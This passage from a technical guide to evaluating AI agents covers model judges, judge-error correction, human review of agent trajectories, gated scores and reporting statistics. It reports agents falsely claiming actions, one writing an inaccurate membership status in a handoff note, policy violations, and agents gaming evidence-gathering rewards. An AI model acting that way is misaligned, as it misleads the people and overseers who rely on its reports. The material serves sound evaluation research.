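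A rule can also be exact but check something slightly different from what the evaluation is meant to measure. In another case, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in HR, could have known about a design discussion. The expected answer was no, because the discussion was recorded in meeting transcripts that HR staff can't open. The agent answered yes because Patty had attended a meeting with the same colleagues. Its reasoning was weak, but the rule establishes only that Patty couldn't open the transcripts, and she could have learned about the discussion in person.

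Flynt mistakenly reports a score of 0.230 for this attempt, which is the weighted average before any penalty, even though GroundEval counted seven access violations. One advantage of scoring with rules is that anyone can redo the calculation and find such mistakes.

Some checks need more than a log. If a developer pastes evidence into the prompt in advance, no tool call records it. A log can show that the harness sent the photograph of Room 2, but not what the photograph shows. On a site the evaluator controls, someone can label each photograph beforehand so that a rule can check the agent's claim of a sea view against the label. *ROAM-Bench* does something similar with its simulator's record of objects. This works only for claims the evaluator foresaw. If an agent recommends a table because of its slim legs, there will probably be no label to check.

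### What model judges get wrong

In 2025, model judges were too unreliable to replace people. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rules with the labels of six experts, who marked 1,302 attempts by web agents as successes or failures. A scorer's precision is the share of its reported successes that the experts also called successes. Its recall is the share of the experts' successes that it found. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes the scorer reports for each one the experts labelled.

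| | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |

The rules were too strict. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The GPT-4o judge was too lenient, but no other model judge had higher precision. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time on the one set of attempts that two of them labelled.

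The judges often accepted an agent's claims without verifying them. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. After several failed attempts, another agent wrote that it had applied a search filter, and the judge repeated the claim.

Newer judges are better, and a careful procedure helps. In *EVIDENT*, whose three success rates appeared above, Nam and colleagues don't accept the agent's thoughts as evidence. Their judge works in three steps:

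1. It writes down the text and visual details in each screenshot.
2. It matches these items to the claims in the agent's answer and to the list of required evidence.
3. It decides whether the items support the claims. The prompt tells it to reject a claim if its own explanation depends on words such as "likely" or "suggests".

To validate this procedure, people and model judges each sorted 126 trajectories into failures, grounded successes and the two kinds of ungrounded success. The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the same label as people in 115 cases (91.3%). GPT-5.4-mini matched people in 111 cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 116.

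When the evidence was first extracted as text, the main judge agreed with people on 89–97% of trajectories, depending on their length. When Nam and colleagues gave the same model the raw screenshots instead, either all at once at reduced size or in groups of eight, agreement was only 58–72%. Small images lose detail, and a judge that sees only eight screenshots at a time lacks context from the others.

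But extraction also causes errors, because later steps can't recover a detail that the first step left out. Visual tasks made up a third of the sample but accounted for 6 of the main judge's 11 mismatches. In one, an agent recommended a table with a round top and slim legs, both clearly visible in the table's photograph. The extracted text mentioned neither feature, and none of the three judges recognised the answer as grounded.

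In the earlier recreation-area example, the main judge accepted the agent's unsupported claims. The other two judges decided that the agent had never seen the photographs, because their extracted evidence contained only text. An evaluator could probably avoid some of these errors by having the judge check the original screenshot whenever a claim is about a picture.

Three people also reviewed all 27 attempts by Gemini in which the main judge had found required evidence missing. All three agreed with the judge on 25. This is good evidence that the judge raises few false alarms of this kind, but it doesn't show how many such attempts the judge missed.

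A label can also be correct when the verdict on one of its checks is wrong. When the agent recommended a data analytics course without opening its page, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the course's title as evidence of its content. Nam and colleagues corrected this verdict by hand, but the label stayed the same because the agent had also failed to check whether the course suited beginners. Anyone reporting how often agents meet each check should therefore validate the verdicts on individual checks separately from the labels.

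When an agent writes a research report, every citation needs to be judged. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, published in May 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test system that writes a report from a set of trusted documents and then uses three model judges to check each citation. The first checks whether the source supports the claim, the second whether the report left out part of the source's message, and the third whether the source is strong enough for the claim. A report that quotes only the favourable half of a study could pass the first check and fail the second.

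Each verdict and its rationale go into a record that a person can inspect. This makes individual mistakes easier to find, but NIST gives no error rates for the judges, so an organisation that adopts them would have to measure those rates itself.

### Correcting a rate for judge errors

Suppose a judge reports that 60% of an agent's attempts were grounded. To estimate the true rate, the evaluator needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of grounded attempts that it passes, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of ungrounded attempts that it fails. If the true rate is $p$, the judge reports

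$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{0.60 + 0.85 - 1}{0.95 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.80} \approx 0.56.$$

That means 5,625 of 10,000 attempts are grounded, and the judge passes about 5,344 of them. It also wrongly passes about 656 of the other 4,375, for a total of 6,000 passes.

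The error is larger when grounded attempts are rare. If only 10% of attempts are grounded, the same judge passes 23% of attempts as grounded, because there are many more ungrounded attempts for it to pass by mistake. The judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between agents, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.

A single correction for all agents assumes that the judge treats them equally, and it may not. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Lù and colleagues found these success rates:

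| | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agent | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL agent | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The judge overrated the GPT-4o agent by about 8 points and the Qwen agent by about 19, which reversed the experts' ranking of the two. The benchmark's rules also reversed it. A correction that applies the same sensitivity and specificity to both agents can't restore the experts' ranking, because it preserves the order of the reported rates. The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each agent, from attempts that people have labelled.

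Those estimates are uncertain as well. If people labelled 40 attempts as ungrounded and the judge failed 85% of them, the standard error of the specificity is nearly 6 points. Changing the specificity by that much in either direction moves the corrected rate in the example from 56% to about 53% or 59%.

An overall agreement figure, such as the 91.3% for *EVIDENT*, isn't enough for the correction. If wrong passes and wrong failures were equally common, the judge's mistakes would cancel out in the reported rate. If all the mistakes were of one kind, the rate in that sample would be off by almost 9 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore publish how often each kind of error occurs, preferably with visual tasks counted separately.

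### When people accept a sensible-looking process

All of this treats human labels as correct, but a plausible trajectory can mislead people too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a browser agent, each with 12 participants who all worked at a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

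In the second study, participants judged finished attempts with the help of one of three summaries.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong results | Correct judgments of right results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

When participants accepted a wrong result, they most often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical". The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, was the least effective at exposing errors. Each summary came with different tasks, though, which could explain part of the difference.

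The third study compared the agent's full record with an interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 73% of the results correctly with the record alone and 77% with the list, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with or without the list.

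The list did help them catch errors faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271 without it. But when they missed an error, they were also more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record indicated that it was, so it could show a green tick for a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

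Participants who saw only the record approved 33 of 48 results, but only 24 of the 48 were correct. Their verdicts would have given a success rate of 69% instead of 50%. They weren't trained annotators and had a soft limit of five minutes, so experts would probably do better. The participants averaged almost four minutes per attempt. At that pace, one person would need about 84 hours to review the 1,302 attempts in *AgentRewardBench*.

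These results are a reason to be wary of rubrics that ask reviewers whether an agent's path looks sensible, since that impression misled the participants. Specific questions are safer. For example, a reviewer of the hotel booking could write down what the photograph of Room 2 shows before reading the agent's description of it.

### Scores for single steps

Some evaluators want to know which step made an attempt succeed or fail. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (August 2026), He, Shi and colleagues argue that identifying that step is much harder than it looks. They distinguish three levels of analysis, and a good answer at one level doesn't provide an answer at another. At the action level, an evaluator predicts what the agent will do next. The task level measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the step level tests whether a particular action changed the outcome.

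For the step level, they define the effect of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$ at step $t$ as

$$\theta_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t, a'] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t, a],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $h_t$ is everything that happened before the step. Measuring it means returning to that point in the attempt and running the rest many times.

He et al. estimated the effects of individual steps taken by agents that read a bug report and look for the files that need changing. They replayed the agents' attempts from 190 points in 38 tasks, for a total of 1,901 replays over 12.7 hours. About 5% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

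The steps may still have had an effect. With eight replays per point, the outcome didn't vary at all in about half of the measurements, so the method could easily have missed small effects. He and colleagues found that the task the agent was working on explained 64% of the remaining variation in how unpredictable the outcome was, compared with about 20% expected by chance, while the position of the step explained almost none.

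A model judge will name a decisive step when asked, but its choice can depend on whether it sees what happened afterward. He et al. asked a judge to pick the decisive step in 70 attempts, both with and without seeing what followed each step. When the judge could see what followed, it chose a later step in 59 attempts and the same step in 10. The average shift was about half the length of the attempt. Two other judges showed the same tendency on a smaller set.

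When the judge was given the whole attempt, 90% of the steps it selected had opened or revealed a file that needed changing, compared with 41% of all steps. The judge was therefore good at finding relevant steps, but a relevant step may have made no difference to the outcome.

Judges sometimes have good reason to use hindsight. If an agent makes a mistake and corrects it two steps later, a reviewer can reasonably decide not to blame the mistake for a failure. But a score based on the whole attempt doesn't measure the effect of the step at the time the agent took it.

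This critique doesn't affect most of the evidence and order checks above, because they aren't meant to identify causes. If an agent issues a refund without reading the charge, the refund is unsupported even if reading the charge would have led to the same refund. The critique applies more directly to benchmarks that grade the usefulness of each step. It also applies to *See2Think*'s measure of feedback uptake, which depends on a judge's choice of the most important drawing step.

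The number of replays needed for a precise estimate limits what an evaluator can learn about a single attempt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether opening the photograph of Room 2 made the hotel agent more likely to book the right room. If the agent succeeds about half the time, eight replays with the photograph and eight without it estimate the difference in success rate with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 replays of each kind.

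Counterfactual tests avoid much of this cost by averaging over many tasks, but they can't be used to judge a single attempt. The study by He and colleagues covered only searching for files, and individual steps may matter more in other tasks. In the hotel task, for example, a single photograph can contain the deciding fact.

### Training agents on a process measure

A developer who can score evidence gathering may also want to reward it during training. In the five-room hotel from earlier, the shortcut agent was right 75% of the time by booking the top room. Suppose the developer rewards a correct booking only if the agent has first opened all five photographs. The agent could open every photograph, ignore them all, and book the top room as before. It would still pass both the outcome score and the evidence check in 75% of attempts. If the site shuffled its list, the agent would be right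 only 20% of the time, but its evidence score would still be perfect.

The evidence on whether trained agents behave like this is thin. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that looking more often doesn't necessarily help. It reports that open models for image questions often call tools in more than 80% or 90% of cases, even when the original image contains the answer. The paper's own model, Metis, called tools in 2% of cases, compared with 98% for a model trained by a standard method, and was more accurate. But existing training methods focus on completing the task, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when developers reward the looking itself.

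Yan and colleagues train Metis with a reward for using fewer tools. A correct answer after $T$ tool calls earns

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. This is reasonable for Metis, which has the image from the start. On the hotel site, where the agent has to open a photograph to see it, the same reward would favour ungrounded success. A lucky booking without any photographs would earn 1, and a correct booking after opening three would earn only a quarter.

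The training experiments by Rmus and colleagues and by Foutter and colleagues, described earlier, are more relevant to the question, but neither rewarded an agent for gathering evidence and then tested whether the agent used that evidence.

A developer who uses such a reward can run that test directly by keeping some counterfactual tasks, such as the hotel task with swapped photographs, out of training.

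## Reporting process measures beside task success

After scoring the hotel agent's bookings, its evidence gathering and the order of its steps, an evaluator still has to decide how to report the results. A customer choosing between two agents would like a single number, while a developer wants to know what to fix. Combining the same scores in different ways can also change which agent ranks first.

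### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest method is to give each score its own column. *BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, separately reports how often they reached the goal, met the process requirements and met the protection requirements. Models passed the process checks in 18.7% to 96.0% of runs and the protection checks in 87.3% to 100%, so a developer can see that process is the bigger problem. But separate columns don't show whether the same attempts passed each check. If 80% of attempts succeed and 75% have the required evidence, the share with both could be from 55% to 75%.

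A strict product gives that share directly. The evaluator scores each check 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, as in *ROAM-Bench*'s strict success and the grounded success rate of Nam and colleagues. The product doesn't show which check an attempt failed, or how badly. Scoring errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of faultless attempts on each of six checks, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$ of those attempts pass.

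A weighted average gives partial credit, but a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any set of positive weights. For example, if evidence gathering has a weight of 0.3, an agent that never gathers evidence but is perfect at everything else scores 0.7, higher than an agent that scores 0.6 on every measure.

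Some evaluators adjust the average to limit this. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity falls below 30. As a result, several of its published totals are exactly 30 and don't distinguish between those agents. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which approaches zero when any component does. For three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.10. The paper avoids the minimum because a single badly calibrated component could then determine the result.

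A gate disqualifies an attempt for certain failures and scores other attempts normally. In a manufacturing task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent whose machining program causes a collision scores 0, however close the simulated part is to the right shape. When every score is 1 or 0, applying a gate is the same as multiplying the scores, but the evaluator chooses which checks can disqualify an attempt, so a slow or clumsy success can still count. A gated score doesn't reflect severity, because a trivial violation is penalized as much as a dangerous one.

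### Gating in practice: Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a gate to customer-service agents. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, dates from March 2026 and has four axes:

| Axis | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Utility | Whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own test |
| Efficiency | Turns, time, tokens, tool calls and redundant work |
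| Interaction quality | Tone, privacy, answering questions and respecting the customer's wishes |
| Procedural integrity | Obeying the policy, stating it correctly, reporting data accurately, and doing what the agent says it has done |

A corrupt success is an attempt that reaches the correct end state but violates the procedure. Six checks can disqualify an attempt: the four parts of procedural integrity, respecting the customer's wishes, and answering the customer's questions. If $U$ is 1 for a success and $I_j$ is 1 when the attempt passes check $j$, the gated score is

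$$U' = U \prod_{j=1}^{6} I_j.$$

Cao and colleagues tested three models on TAU-bench, with four runs per task.

| | Retail success | Retail after gate | Retail successes disqualified | Airline success | Airline after gate | Airline successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

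The gate moved Mistral from second place to third in retail but didn't change the airline ranking. It also made consistent success rare. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24% without a violation in any of them, the best gated result of the three models.

In one corrupt success, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed the regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note when it transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark passed the attempt because the agent had looked up the account and hadn't changed the database.

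However, many corrupt successes have little to do with grounding. Of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes on airline tasks, 13 involved policy violations such as unauthorised compensation or needless transfers, and only 2 involved misreported data. An agent can read every record it needs, book the right flight and still fail the gate because it ignored a question.

GPT-5 was also the judge, and it may have scored its own attempts more leniently. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. The airline tasks also include the faulty ones that Kirgis and colleagues found.

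The share of successes that a gate disqualifies also depends heavily on its rules. On a later version of the airline test, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found a violation in only 1 of 152 successes in one set of runs and 10 of 189 in another. The outcome check in that test compares the final database with the expected one, so an attempt that makes a forbidden change often fails anyway. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But 449 of the 723 violations it found across all of Claude's attempts were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A gate that included this rule would disqualify many attempts for reasons unrelated to evidence.

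Evaluators should therefore publish how many successes each rule disqualified. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, does this. Its agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those successes broke at least one rule. In 126 of the 254, the agent acted or sent a message without evidence, most often by acting before it had obtained any. Checking only for evidence would disqualify 14% of the successes, while applying all the rules disqualifies 28%.

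### A scorecard for 200 attempts

Suppose an evaluator runs the hotel agent once on each of 200 booking tasks, and each task has one right room. Each row of this invented scorecard adds a condition to the row above.

| The agent | Attempts | Share of all 200 | 95% interval | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the right room | 160 | 80% | 73.9–85.0% | |
| Also observed the required evidence | 120 | 60% | 53.1–66.5% | 75% |
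| Observed it before booking | 100 | 50% | 43.1–56.9% | 83% |
| Also booked in line with its stated reasoning | 85 | 42.5% | 35.9–49.4% | 85% |

The 40 failed bookings need ordinary debugging. In another 40 attempts, the agent booked the right room without checking the required evidence. The developer should find out which shortcut it took, for instance by shuffling the list of rooms, and then change the agent so that it opens the photographs.

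In 20 attempts, the agent looked at the photographs only after booking. It can evidently find them, so it may be enough for the harness to block booking until it has sent the photographs to the model. In another 15 attempts, the agent looked first, but its booking contradicted its reasoning. The booking was right, so the written conclusion must have been wrong, and the developer should examine how the agent interprets the photographs before changing how it clicks.

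The table counts each attempt only at the first check it fails. Some of the 40 bookings without evidence may also contradict the agent's reasoning, so 15 is a minimum for that problem. A separate pass rate for each check, over all 200 attempts, would give the full count and also show how many of the failed bookings came from agents that had seen the right photograph.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula,

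$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for pass/fail results in small evaluations. The more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, becomes far too narrow near 0% and 100%, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If an agent passed all 20 of its attempts, that interval would run from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. Neither formula allows for a judge's mistakes, which need the separate correction described earlier.

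The overlap between the intervals for 60% and 50% doesn't cast doubt on the drop, because both rows describe the same attempts, and 20 of those attempts failed the order check. The intervals indicate how far the agent's rates might differ on new tasks of the same kind.

### Repeated runs and missing runs

A single run per task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. If an agent passes $c$ of its $n$ runs on a task, the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, all passed is

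$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the average over tasks is called pass^k. An agent that passes four of five runs has a pass^2 of $6/10$ on that task. An evaluator can calculate this for the bottom row of the scorecard as well as the top one. On *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol met all the requirements in 61.3% of single runs, but its rate for doing so three times was 40.0%.

Repeated runs also show whether a small improvement is real. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a coding benchmark and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

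An evaluator can compare two agents on the same tasks with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks on which they did equally well. If $b$ tasks favour one agent and $c$ favour the other, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With $b = 20$ and $c = 8$, the statistic is $144/28 \approx 5.1$, so the difference is significant.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace adding new ones, because runs of the same task tend to end alike. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) accounted for this by resampling whole groups of related trials, which made its intervals about four times as wide for a typical model. If the 200 hotel attempts were five runs of each of 40 tasks, and all five runs of a task always had the same outcome, the interval for the 80% success rate would be 65–90% instead of 74–85%.

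Reported results can also omit runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. If 20 of the 40 failed hotel attempts were crashes and the evaluator left them out, the success rate would rise from 80% to 89%.

### What the agent had to work with

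A score depends on the harness as well as the model. On tasks with images in *Harness-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi scored 28.1 in one harness and 72.7 in another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), however, three models kept the same order in three harnesses, and the choice of harness mainly affected how much their results varied between runs. A reader can't tell which case applies unless the evaluator names the harness and, ideally, tests more than one.

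The report should also list every input channel. Nam and colleagues' harness, for example, gives the agent a text observation with each screenshot, but their judge sees only the screenshots. A grounded success on one of their visual tasks shows that the evidence was on screen, but the agent may have read it in the text. Reporting a blind score, measured without images, beside the success rate helps show how much the agent needed the images. If the hotel agent booked the right room in 110 of 200 tasks without images, its 80% success rate with images would be weak evidence that it can judge a view.

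### Why cheap log counts don't measure grounding

Defining required evidence for every task is slow, whereas a program can extract some statistics from any log. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six such statistics in DualViewEval, a method for predicting an agent's score on a full benchmark from a few tasks. The table shows these six statistics for two agents from the hotel example. Both agents start by opening the list of rooms, later book Room 2, and finish by opening the confirmation page. Agent A also opens the three photographs before booking, while Agent B opens none.

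| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 3 |
| Share of tool calls that failed | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of tool calls (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Share of calls that check something | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Made the change the task required | 1 | 1 |
| Share of changes with a read before and a successful check after | 1 | 1 |

Agent B has no visual evidence for its booking, yet its calls are more varied and a higher share of them are checks, only because it made fewer calls. Agent C, which booked Room 2 and then opened its photograph, would also score 1 on the last measure, because the list of rooms counts as the read and the photograph as the check. None of the six measures accounts for what the agent needed to see.

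Guo and colleagues chose statistics associated with benchmark scores and don't present them as measures of grounding. Adding these statistics to the outcomes of 20 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, reduced the average prediction error from 4.1 to 3.8 percentage points. On their own, the statistics can be useless for prediction, with an average error of 50 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

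The counts also depend on the harness. On a coding benchmark, checks made up 66% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calls in a harness called Agentless, 11% in OpenHands and 9% in SWE-agent. The model solved the most tasks in OpenHands. Within Agentless, checks made up about 65% of calls for both Qwen2.5-72B and OpenAI's o1, but Qwen solved 27% of the tasks and o1 solved 48%. Developers can still use these counts to notice a broken tool or a rise in costs.

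### Questions to ask about an agent evaluation

1. Which model and harness did the evaluator test, and what could the agent read besides the images?
2. What did the same agent score without the images, and what would random actions score?
3. Who decided what evidence each task requires, and do competent people meet that requirement when they succeed?
4. Did the evaluator check that the agent had the evidence when it acted, or only that the evidence appears somewhere in the log?
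5. How many attempts passed all the checks together, and how many failed each one?
6. If a gate disqualified successes, which rules did they break, and would the ranking change without the least important rule?
7. Who or what scored the attempts, and how often did it wrongly pass or wrongly fail each agent?
8. How many different tasks and runs per task are behind each figure, and what happened to the runs that crashed?
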